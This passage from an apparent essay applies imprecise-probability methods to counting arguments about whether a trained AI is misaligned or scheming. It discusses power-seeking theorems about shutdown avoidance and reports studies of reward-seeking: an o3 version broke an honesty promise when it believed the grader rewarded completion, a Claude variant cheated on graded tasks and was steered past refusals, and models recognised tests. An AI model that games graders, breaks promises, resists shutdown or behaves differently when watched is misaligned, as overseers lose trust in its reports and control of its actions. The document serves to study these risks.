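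*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2008) proves that the vacuous set is also the only one that meets a very strict standard of neutrality. Under this standard, a company's willingness to bet should not change under any relabelling of the possibilities, including one that merges them all. If the company would accept a bet that loses money when the system wants to compute digits of pi, then relabelling every goal as that one would require it to accept a bet that loses money whatever happens. The company can avoid this only by refusing every bet that could lose, which is how someone with the vacuous set behaves.

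That makes the vacuous set a natural model of complete ignorance, but the company is not completely ignorant. It knows, for instance, that its developers designed the training to produce one of the ten aligned goals. It would also struggle to defend some functions in the set, such as one that gives probability 1 to computing the digits of pi and 0 to computing the digits of any other constant.

Alternatively, the company could include only priors that someone might defend. Spreading probability evenly over single goals, over the four kinds, and over "aligned" and "misaligned" gave alignment a probability of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.5, so a set with these three priors gives a range of 0.01 to 0.5. Adding every weighted average of the three fills in the range without widening it. Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, relies on the more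 general fact that the highest and lowest probabilities lie at the corners of such a set, so only the corners need checking. Cozman uses sets partly because experts may disagree, and the three priors could be the opinions of three experts the company consulted.

None of these experts thinks alignment more likely than misalignment, but that depends on whom the company consults. If it also included the two contrived partitions, the range would be about 0.001 to 0.91. All of these priors come from ways of counting goals rather than from views about what training favours, which is what the company is uncertain about.

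The range for alignment also does not determine the other ranges. If the prior that gives alignment 0.5 spreads the other 0.5 over the 990 misaligned goals, the probability of scheming runs from 0.25 to 0.80 across the set. If it spreads the other 0.5 over the three kinds of misaligned goals instead, the range for scheming starts at 0.17, although the range for alignment is the same.

### Half a uniform prior

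Someone who partly trusts a prior can mix it with other distributions. Statisticians call the result an ε-contaminated set. It contains every function of the form

*r* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε*q*,

where *p* is the prior they partly trust, *q* can be any distribution at all, and ε is the share of the weight that goes to *q*. In Cozman's example, a mechanic's prior gives a car battery a 0.75 chance of being old. With ε at 0.2, the chance runs from 0.8 × 0.75, which is 0.6, up to 0.6 + 0.2, which is 0.8. As *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes, setting ε to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian reasoning with one prior, and setting it to 1 gives full ambiguity.

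If the company mixes the uniform prior over single goals half and half with any other distribution *q*, the probability of alignment ranges from 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, when *q* gives alignment probability 0, to 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505, when *q* gives it probability 1. The width of the range is ε, the weight on *q*, whichever prior the company starts from. If it started from an even spread over the four kinds, the range would be 0.125 to 0.625.

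Slightly more trust in the uniform prior would settle the matter. If ε is below about 0.495, every function in the set makes misalignment more likely than not. So a company that gives the uniform prior 51% of the weight and has no idea about the rest should still conclude that the system is probably misaligned. This supports the counting argument less than the modest figure of 51% may suggest, because giving the uniform prior any fixed weight means accepting, to that extent, two disputed claims: that single goals are the right things to count, and that ignorance justifies spreading credence evenly over them.

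The company could also require *q* to give each of the four kinds 0.25, but let it divide that in any way within a kind. The probability of alignment is then exactly 0.13 and the probability of scheming exactly 0.525. The set is still imprecise about single goals, but not about alignment and scheming, which matter most to the company.

### A limit on the ratio between goals

The company might instead choose a number *c* and keep every probability function on which no goal is more than *c* times as probable as any other. This set is a simple case of what statisticians call a density ratio class. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) traces such classes to a 1981 paper by DeRobertis and Hartigan and uses them because prior information rarely determines a single prior.

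Suppose there are *N* goals, of which *k* are aligned, and let *m* be the probability of the least probable goal. Every goal then has a probability between *m* and *cm*. Alignment is most probable when each aligned goal has probability *cm* and each misaligned goal has probability *m*. The aligned goals then have a total of *ckm* and the misaligned ones a total of (*N* − *k*)*m*. Dividing the aligned total by the sum of the two cancels *m* and gives the upper bound,

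*ck* / (*ck* + *N* − *k*).

Alignment is least probable when each misaligned goal has *c* times the probability of each aligned one, which gives the lower bound,

*k* / (*k* + *c*(*N* − *k*)).

With *c* = 1, both bounds equal *k*/*N* and the set contains only the uniform prior. With *c* = 10, the company's upper bound is 100/1,090, or about 0.09, and its lower bound is 10/9,910, or about 0.001. The upper bound exceeds one half only if *ck* > *N* − *k*, which here means *c* > 99. With *c* = 1,000, the range is about 0.00001 to 0.91.

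A company that chooses a limit of *c* = 10 excludes two of the three uniform priors. An even spread over the four kinds makes each aligned goal 80 times as probable as each unrelated long-term aim. An even spread over "aligned" and "misaligned" makes each aligned goal 99 times as probable as each misaligned one.

The ratio also depends on what the company counts. If it applies *c* = 10 to the four kinds instead of the single goals, the probability of alignment ranges from about 0.03 to 0.77, and it can exceed one half whenever *c* is above 3. If the company keeps the single goals but splits each of the ten aligned ones into 100 versions, the range becomes 0.09 to 0.91. If the list of goals is infinite, no finite limit is possible, for the same reason that no uniform prior is.

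| Set of credences | Alignment | Misalignment | Scheming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every probability function | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The three uniform priors | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 0.80 |
| Half uniform over goals, half anything | 0.005 to 0.505 | 0.495 to 0.995 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| No goal more than 10 times as probable as another | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.91 to 0.999 | 0.29 to 0.98 |

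### The premise that training has no known bias

Counting arguments typically include the premise that nobody knows of a reason why training would favour aligned goals. Whether this is enough to conclude "probably misaligned" depends on how the company represents its ignorance.

Walley distinguished evidence of symmetry from symmetry of evidence, and De Cooman and Miranda explain the difference with a coin. One bet pays a euro for heads and costs a euro for tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone who knows that the coin is symmetrical is indifferent between the bets and would swap one for the other for any payment, however small. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may be undecided between them, although a single prior would give both people a credence of 0.5 in heads.

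If the company had evidence that training treats all 1,000 goals alike, it would be willing to swap a ticket that pays out if the system wants to compute digits of pi for one that pays out if it wants to keep the software working. Every function in the company's set would then have to give each goal a probability of 0.001, and misalignment would be 99% probable. But the premise is only that the company has no evidence of a bias. In that case, the set as a whole should perhaps treat the goals alike, but the individual functions in it need not give them equal probabilities. The half-and-half mixture and the ratio limit both produce sets of this kind. If either set contains a function that gives digits of pi a higher probability than working software, it also contains the same function with those two probabilities swapped.

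Under the principle of indifference, if we have no reason to think that training favours aligned goals, we can conclude that an AI is probably misaligned, at least if single goals are the right things to count. We can't conclude this under a set of credences, because credence functions that strongly favour the aligned goals stay in the set until we have a reason to remove them. Not knowing of a bias towards alignment isn't a reason to remove them, or to remove the functions that strongly favour scheming.

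With a ratio limit of 10, every function in the set makes misalignment at least 91% probable. This result depends on the limit as well as the count, because the limit adds the assumption that no goal is more than 10 times as probable as another. Anyone who concludes "probably misaligned" in this way has to defend that limit, or at least some limit below 99.

A defender of the counting argument could reply that people accept such limits all the time. In Carlsmith's town with one murderer among 1,000 people, the vacuous set absurdly allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a particular resident is the murderer. A ratio limit of 10 narrows the range to between about 0.0001 and 0.01, which seems much more sensible. One answer is that goals are different because the developers chose their training to get one of the ten aligned goals, whereas nobody arranged the town to make the murderer likely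 to be one of ten particular residents. The developers may have failed, since the training record fits all 1,000 goals equally well. But the possibility that they succeeded is a reason to keep functions on which the aligned goals are hundreds of times as probable as the others.

Another reply is that the set only records the company's uncertainty about which single prior is right. De Cooman and Miranda accept that their distinction disappears on this interpretation. If the evidence is symmetrical between the goals, the right prior must be symmetrical too, so only the uniform prior remains. The argument for keeping priors that favour alignment therefore works best if the set is the company's actual state of belief. It can also work if there is one right prior and the evidence is not symmetrical. The company does know different things about working software and digits of pi.

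A person can lack any reason to favour one possibility over another, under any description of them. But De Cooman and Miranda prove that nobody can coherently believe in symmetry under every relabelling. To treat a bet as unchanged when every goal is relabelled "digits of pi", the company would have to be certain that the system wants digits of pi. Doing the same with "working software" would require certainty that the system wants working software, and the company can't coherently be certain of both.

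### What the count still supports

All four sets have an upper probability of misalignment of at least 0.99, so their lower probability of alignment is at most 0.01. The company therefore can't use the count to justify confidence that its system is aligned. Rejecting the uniform prior does not help, because the set that replaces it still contains probability functions on which misalignment is almost certain.

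The number 99 is useful even to someone who has no ratio limit. For alignment to be more likely than not, the average aligned goal has to be more than 99 times as probable as the average misaligned one. For alignment to be 90% probable, the factor has to be 891. These figures measure how strongly training would have to favour aligned goals, so they turn a vague disagreement about ignorance into a question about training. If only one goal in a million were aligned, the factor needed for a probability of one half would be 999,999. Carlsmith's toy calculation showed that a long training run might produce even a factor that large.

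The same arithmetic applies to people who are confident that scheming is unlikely. Applied to the running example, Belrose and Pope's credence of 0.1% or less would require the average goal that does not lead to scheming to be about 4,000 times as probable as the average goal that does.

Carlsmith's hazy argument, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantive weight, holds up better under these credences than the strict one. The lower probability of scheming is 0.25 with the three uniform priors, 0.29 with the ratio limit, 0.40 with the half-and-half mixture, and 0 only with the vacuous set. So someone who can justify ruling out the most extreme priors can accept the hazy argument without settling on a partition. If they don't rule those priors out, they can agree only that scheming *might* deserve a lot of weight.

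### A theorem about any starting credences

One well-known result seems to offer more than this, because it holds for any prior. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which actions move an agent between states and each state carries a reward. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

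A simplified Pac-Man game from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows how the proof works. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and eat either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four. More generally, whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of the cherry or the apple gives an arrangement in which Pac-Man prefers to live. Each arrangement that favours death thus corresponds to two that favour survival.

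Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to distributions over reward functions. They take any distribution and rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way. In at least half of the resulting distributions, the action that keeps more options open is more likely to be optimal. This holds whether the original distribution is even, lopsided, or entirely concentrated on one reward function.

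The theorem establishes that, for each starting distribution, avoiding shutdown comes out ahead in at least half of the rearrangements that do not result in a tie. A defender of credal sets might welcome this, since they can confidently assert a conclusion that holds on every function in a set. But the theorem does not establish that avoiding shutdown is probable on every starting distribution. For example, someone who is certain that Pac-Man gets 10 from death should be certain that he will go left, which is consistent with the theorem. Turner and colleagues give a similar example.

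Across a set of six probability functions, each of which assigns probability 1 to a different arrangement of the utilities, the probability that Pac-Man survives ranges from 0 to 1. The figure of 2/3 depends on spreading credence evenly over the six arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" implies a counting measure on each family of rearrangements, and that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is a reason not to treat the rearrangements as equally likely.

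The theorem applies directly to the starting distribution in one case, when that distribution already treats all the states alike. Rearranging the states then leaves the distribution unchanged, so keeping options open is at least as likely to be optimal under it. But such a distribution is a single symmetrical prior, so the conclusion again relies on something like the principle of indifference.

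Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to cases where each arrangement that favours the smaller set of outcomes corresponds to *n* different ones that favour the larger set. At least *n* times as many arrangements then favour the larger set. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2. The company's ratio limit also applies here. If no arrangement is more than *c* times as probable as another, the probability of choosing death is at most *c*/(*c* + *n*), so it can exceed one half only if *c* is greater than *n*. With *n* = 99, this is the same threshold as for the 1,000 goals.

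Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent does not have to be optimal. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. For example, the procedure might read a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will tend to be more retargetable, but describe this as speculation. They also warn that a trained agent might not be trying to maximise the reward used to train it.

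### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) bring the theorem closer to the company's problem by applying it to training-compatible goals. They represent a goal as a reward function and count it as compatible if the agent's actions in training were the best ones according to that function. Compatibility doesn't depend on the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, so one can rearrange those rewards freely and still have a training-compatible goal.

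They then imagine that the agent faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on, and can only reach states it did not visit in training. Suppose a training-compatible goal makes shutting down optimal, even though the agent can visit the shutdown state only once and could instead carry on to a state it can revisit again and again. The shutdown state must then have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards gives another training-compatible goal, under which shutting down is no longer optimal because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on. If there are *n* such revisitable states and the agent cares enough about the future, each allows a different swap, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 99 such states, that is 99%.

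Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that the agent is "likely" to avoid shutdown assumes that training draws a goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax. Without this assumption, the proof gives the company a larger and more carefully constructed version of its table, in which most entries lead to bad behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on the theorem in discussing why AI systems might resist human control, describes the result as analytic rather than experimental. It leaves open whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

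### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises these theorems in more detail. He argues that, even if one accepts the mathematics, they do not support the claim that many AI agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Part of his complaint is that the theorems are about power in a sense that does not imply danger. An agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or to drink green tea. Avoiding shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it would not make a harmless agent dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but it also finds limits to what that idea predicts. It proves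 that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank all the options an agent might face. It argues that the predictions are better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad's most original objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there.

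This effect can be large. In an invented example, an agent has to choose one of four final states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is shutdown. Shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements of rewards. If the designers replace shutdown with 97 Dreamland states, one of those has the highest reward in 97% of the arrangements.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we have an easy way to make them safe. The other is to insist that a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. Thorstad finds this plausible, but points out that it abandons the reasoning behind the theorem, because we can no longer infer what the agent will do from the number of states.

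This is the partition problem again. Splitting shutdown into 97 states changes the count in the same way as splitting each aligned goal into 100 versions, and neither change is a reason to expect different behaviour. The objection is strong against anyone who infers a probability from the theorem, but weaker against the worry that motivates the theorem. Perhaps an agent would ignore Dreamland because it wants to affect the outside world, which it could not do while counting sheep, and that would also be a reason to avoid shutdown. But the worry then depends on a view about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the count of arrangements adds little to it.

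### Whether an agent could easily have had other values

Thorstad also argues that rearrangements reveal little about how any actual agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many rearrangements would make it do something else. He suggests that Turner and colleagues must therefore be thinking of nearby possibilities. On this interpretation, an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements.

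He tests this on himself with the example of an old lady who wants to cross the street. He assigns a value of 1 to helping her and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be 24 ways to arrange the four values, and 18 of them would make some crime the best option. But listing more crimes does not raise his chance of becoming a criminal to 75%.

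The example shows that equal credence in every arrangement can be unreasonable when we know something about how an agent gets its values, and we know a great deal about how people get theirs. Thorstad extends the conclusion to advanced AI, arguing that even an imperfect capacity for moral learning and imperfect training data would be enough for a superintelligent agent to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That step is less secure, because an agent can know what people consider right without caring about it. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would need to understand what people consider right quite well to perform well in training.

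Thorstad's argument gives the company a reason to keep functions on which its system accepts shutdown, no matter how few arrangements of the rewards lead to that. To discard the functions on which the system resists, the company would need to know that its training shapes values at least roughly as reliably as an ordinary upbringing does. Neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady is evidence for or against that.

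## Updating a single prior and a set on evidence about trained models

When the company learns something new, it updates a single prior by Bayes' rule. With a credal set, it applies the rule to each probability function separately, and the results form the new set. In the committee picture, each member updates independently and leaves only if they had given the evidence a probability of 0. The new lower and upper probabilities come from the remaining members' updated opinions.

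More good training results of the same kind don't change the single prior or any function in the set, because those results are equally probable under all 1,000 goals. To shift credence among the goals, the company needs an observation that is more probable under some than others, such as what the system does when it can make a test pass without repairing anything.

### A favourable test that widens the range

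If the company builds a test that an aligned system is ten times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, and its system passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of alignment by 10. With a uniform prior over single goals, this raises the odds from 10:990 to 100:990 and the credence in alignment from 0.01 to about 0.09.

The credal set in which no goal is more than ten times as probable as another gave alignment a probability between 0.001 and 0.09. The evidence raises the odds at the bottom of the range from 1:990 to 1:99, a probability of 0.01, and the odds at the top from 10:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 0.50. So good news about its system has made the company's range more than five times as wide.

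The odds at the top of the range were 100 times those at the bottom before the test, and they still are, so by that measure the two ends are no further apart. The range of probabilities widened because the same ratio of odds covers more of the probability scale near the middle than near 0 or 1. If the system keeps passing tests of this strength, the range eventually narrows again.

| Tests passed | Alignment, uniform prior over goals | Alignment, ratio limit of 10 |
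| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.999 |

The table assumes that each test provides fresh evidence. If the system passes the second test for the same reason it passed the first, the second adds little.

The figure of 10 to 1 also leaves out differences among the misaligned goals. A schemer that recognises the test will try to pass it. Suppose aligned systems and schemers both pass 90% of the time, while systems with proxy or reward goals pass 9% of the time. Under the uniform prior over goals, a pass raises the credence in alignment only from 0.01 to 0.012, and the credence in scheming from 0.80 to 0.965. Most of the credence that proxy and reward goals lose goes to scheming, because scheming goals outnumber aligned ones 80 to 1 on the list.

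### White's coin

In the first of these examples, with pass rates of 0.9 for aligned systems and 0.09 for misaligned ones, the range would have narrowed to about 0.0001 to 0.01 if the system had failed. With some sets, however, the range for a claim widens whatever the result is, which philosophers call dilation.

The philosopher Roger White devised the best-known example. Take a claim X about which a person knows nothing. Someone writes "X" on the heads side of a fair coin if X is true and on the tails side if it is false, writes "not X" on the other side, and paints over the original markings. The coin lands with "X" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the probability of heads must now equal the probability of X:

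P(heads | "X" faces up) = [½ P(X)] / [½ P(X) + ½ (1 − P(X))] = P(X).

Before the toss, every function in the person's set gave heads a probability of 0.5. After the coin lands with "X" facing up, each function gives heads the same probability it gives X, and those values range from 0 to 1. If "not X" had faced up, each function would have given heads 1 − P(X), and the range would again have been 0 to 1.

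White thinks this counts against sets. Someone who knows nothing about X seems to learn nothing about heads by seeing "X". The person also knows beforehand that the range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side faces up. According to a plausible principle called reflection, people's present credences should match the ones they expect to have after learning more. So the person should already have a range of 0 to 1 for heads, which is absurd for a fair coin.

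Joyce replies that the result of the toss is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. A committee member who is almost sure that X is true should treat seeing "X" as strong evidence of heads, and one who is almost sure that X is false should treat it as strong evidence of tails. A person with no idea about X has to allow for all of these opinions. Reflection also holds for every member individually. The range for heads is the same after either result, but the set differs, because a member who gives X a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after seeing "X" and 0.1 after the other result. The range doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the connection between heads and X.

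Joyce's reply shows that dilation is coherent, but it can still give someone a reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, roughly, that free information has positive expected value for someone with a single prior. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, dilation undermines this result to some extent, though Bradley and Steele argue that part of it survives. Before the toss, the person would pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. After the person sees either side of the coin, some functions in the person's set give the ticket no value, so the person may decline to buy it. Someone who foresees this has a reason not to look at the coin.

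A company could face the same problem with an AI system. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two systems is aligned, and it chooses one by tossing a fair coin. Its credence that the chosen system is aligned is 0.5. A scan of the systems' internals then sorts them into type A and type B, but nobody knows which type is the aligned one. If the chosen system turns out to be type A, the company has learned more about it, but its credence widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The coin toss no longer determines the credence, which now depends entirely on whether type A is the aligned type.

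### Belief inertia

The vacuous set has the opposite problem, because its range stays at 0 to 1 however much evidence of this kind comes in. If the system passes the 10-to-1 test, a function that gave alignment a probability of 1/11 now gives it 0.5, and one that gave it 0.001 now gives it about 0.01. Nearly every function moves, but for any probability between 0 and 1, some function in the set started at the right value to end up there.

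Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce accepts it in cases of complete ignorance. Someone who starts with every possible opinion about a coin's bias and then sees 500 heads and 500 tails still has a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss. Joyce thinks such a person can't learn from the tosses because they have no settled opinion about how tosses should change their mind. Walley was not troubled by belief inertia either. He considered vacuous sets trivial models with little practical use, and pointed out that sets that are only close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions.

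How one moves away from the vacuous set matters, though. Joyce suggested that people who do not share his view of evidence could exclude functions that start very near 0 or 1, along with functions that rule out some range of biases entirely. Vallinder proves that this is not enough. Suppose every function in the set has to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. One permitted function starts at 0.85 and responds to new tosses as if it already rested on 6,000 earlier ones, of which 5,100 were heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is 5,600/7,000, or 0.8. Other permitted functions change even less on the same evidence, so the range from 0.1 to 0.9 never shrinks.

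Vallinder also argues that inertia affects far more than credences about coins. He targets the view that a credal set should contain every function compatible with the evidence. Before there is any evidence, the set includes functions that give almost any probability to almost any claim. The rule that credences should match known chances does not help much, because people rarely know chances for certain. Even to infer a coin's chance from its symmetry, someone must first learn that its size and the time of day make no difference, and their credence in that claim also starts with a range of 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that on this view every credence would stay maximally imprecise until the evidence logically settled the matter, which he finds unacceptable.

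One remedy is to discard functions that gave a very low probability to what happened. But the final set can then depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and it can be empty. Vallinder prefers either to concede that people have some freedom in choosing their starting set or to give the functions different weights that can change. The company used its freedom to choose a starting set when it set a ratio limit of 10. Its evidence did not require that limit, but without some such limit it would have learned nothing from the tests in the table.

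### Three misaligned systems out of twenty

Walley's own repair, which he published in 1996, is the imprecise Dirichlet model. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior over the proportions of several categories, and using one is like adding imaginary cases to the real ones. Suppose there are *N* real cases, of which *n* fall into some category, and *s* imaginary ones, of which a share *t* fall into it. The probability that the next case falls into the category is

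(*n* + *st*) / (*N* + *s*).

A precise Bayesian chooses both *s* and *t*, whereas Walley chooses only *s* and includes a function for every possible *t*, so the probability runs from *n*/(*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*). With no real cases the range is 0 to 1, just as with the vacuous set. But the prior in each function has the weight of only *s* imaginary cases, so the range narrows as real cases come in.

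If researchers could read a system's goal perfectly, they might examine 20 systems from one training process and find that 3 are misaligned. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next system is misaligned would then range from 3/22 to 5/22, or about 0.14 to 0.23. A single prior that is uniform over the share of misaligned systems would give 4/22, or about 0.18, the middle of that range.

A uniform Dirichlet prior over the 1,000 goals gives a very different result. It has the same effect as having already observed 1,000 systems, one with each goal, 990 of them misaligned. The probability that the next system is misaligned is therefore (3 + 990)/(20 + 1,000), or 0.97, although 17 of the 20 systems actually observed were aligned.

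| Starting credences | Next system misaligned, no data | After 3 of 20 | After 150 of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal credence in every sequence of goals | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Uniform Dirichlet over 1,000 goals | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Uniform over the share misaligned | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, *s* = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.150 to 0.152 |

With the uniform Dirichlet prior, the company would have to examine 1,400 systems and find only 15% of them misaligned before its credence in misalignment fell to one half. It would need that many because this prior gives so much weight to the count of goals. A prior that also starts at 0.99 but carries the weight of only two imaginary cases gives a credence of (3 + 1.98)/22, or about 0.23, after the same 20 systems. Walley's set contains that prior. Someone using his model can therefore start by taking the counting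 argument seriously and still let evidence from a modest number of real systems outweigh it.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also avoids the partition problem. The range for misalignment depends only on *n*, *N* and *s*, so it stays the same whether the company divides the possibilities into two classes, four kinds or 1,000 goals, and even if it splits each aligned goal into 100 versions.

Someone still has to choose *s*. Walley suggested 1 or 2. With *s* = 1, the range after 20 systems is 0.14 to 0.19, and with *s* = 10 it is 0.10 to 0.43. Choosing *s* means judging how quickly it is reasonable to learn from cases, which is less mysterious than judging the probability of each goal.

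The model also treats the next system as one more case of the same kind. If the company changes the training process or trains a much more capable system, it has to decide whether the first 20 cases are still relevant.

### What reinforcement learning seems to favour

Nobody has examined 20 real systems this way, because nobody has a perfect way to read their goals. Some indirect evidence, however, comes from tests that can distinguish between goals when a training record cannot. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models do what they believe their grader rewards or what users and developers want. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what users and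 developers want.

To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each authority wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's preferences.

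Both authorities had to appear in the documents because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. The researchers then could not tell from a change in behaviour whom the models were trying to please. They also checked the finished method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and on short coding tasks it identified the right one each time.

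They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

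A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Swapping the preferences shifted the unmodified model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

These results count against the idea that we know nothing about AI goals. A company whose training resembles the o3 run has a reason to drop probability functions that give reward goals hardly any probability. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. In the running example, the test can shift credence from the aligned and proxy goals to the other two kinds, but it cannot distinguish the 100 reward goals from the 800 long-term aims. If only those two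 kinds remained, the probability of scheming would range from 0.44 to 0.99 under a ratio limit of 10.

Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model has in certain situations, and other researchers have found that it is mostly confined to those situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, often with some ingenuity, but it did no worse than the regular version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it would refuse, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused, so a table that gives each system exactly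 one goal cannot represent such a model.

Other researchers are trying to predict which tendencies reinforcement learning will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share π of a model's attempts, its log-odds L change at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π),

where *g* is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. With the same advantage in reward, a behaviour that appears in half of the attempts gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1% of them. According to the report, the equation predicts how behaviours change better than their prevalence before reinforcement learning does on its own.

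This equation depends on how common a behaviour already is and how much reward it earns, not on the number of possible goals. If two behaviours earn the same reward, *g* is 0 and reinforcement learning does not change their relative frequency, just as Bayes' rule does not change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well. The outcome then depends on what the model was like before reinforcement learning, which researchers can measure for behaviours but not directly for goals.

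A tendency can also spread without earning reward itself if it often accompanies one that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such cases using the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait covaries with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Two goals that would earn the same reward could therefore spread to different degrees, depending on which tendencies accompany them.

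In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They break the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, and test the framework across several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

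Evidence like this could replace a ratio limit chosen by feel. If the prediction holds for large models, the company should expect reward goals to gain on narrow proxies, such as making a particular test pass, because pleasing the grader works on every task rather than just some. The implication for long-term aims is less clear, because a schemer also pleases the grader on every task but must first work out that doing so serves its aim.

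### Today's models as a sample

The o3 results give a reason to doubt that one stage of training is a fair sample of another. The two copies' rates of promise-breaking differed by 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one, even though both versions came from the same training run. Anyone who had tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how much the model's behavior would come to depend on its grader.

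Some evidence points the other way. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic's automated tests found less misalignment in models with more pretraining. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. A lower score could mean that a model is better aligned or that it is better at recognising tests, much as "type A" could mean two things in the scan example. Højmark and colleagues likewise saw models side with users because they noticed they were in a test of reward-seeking.

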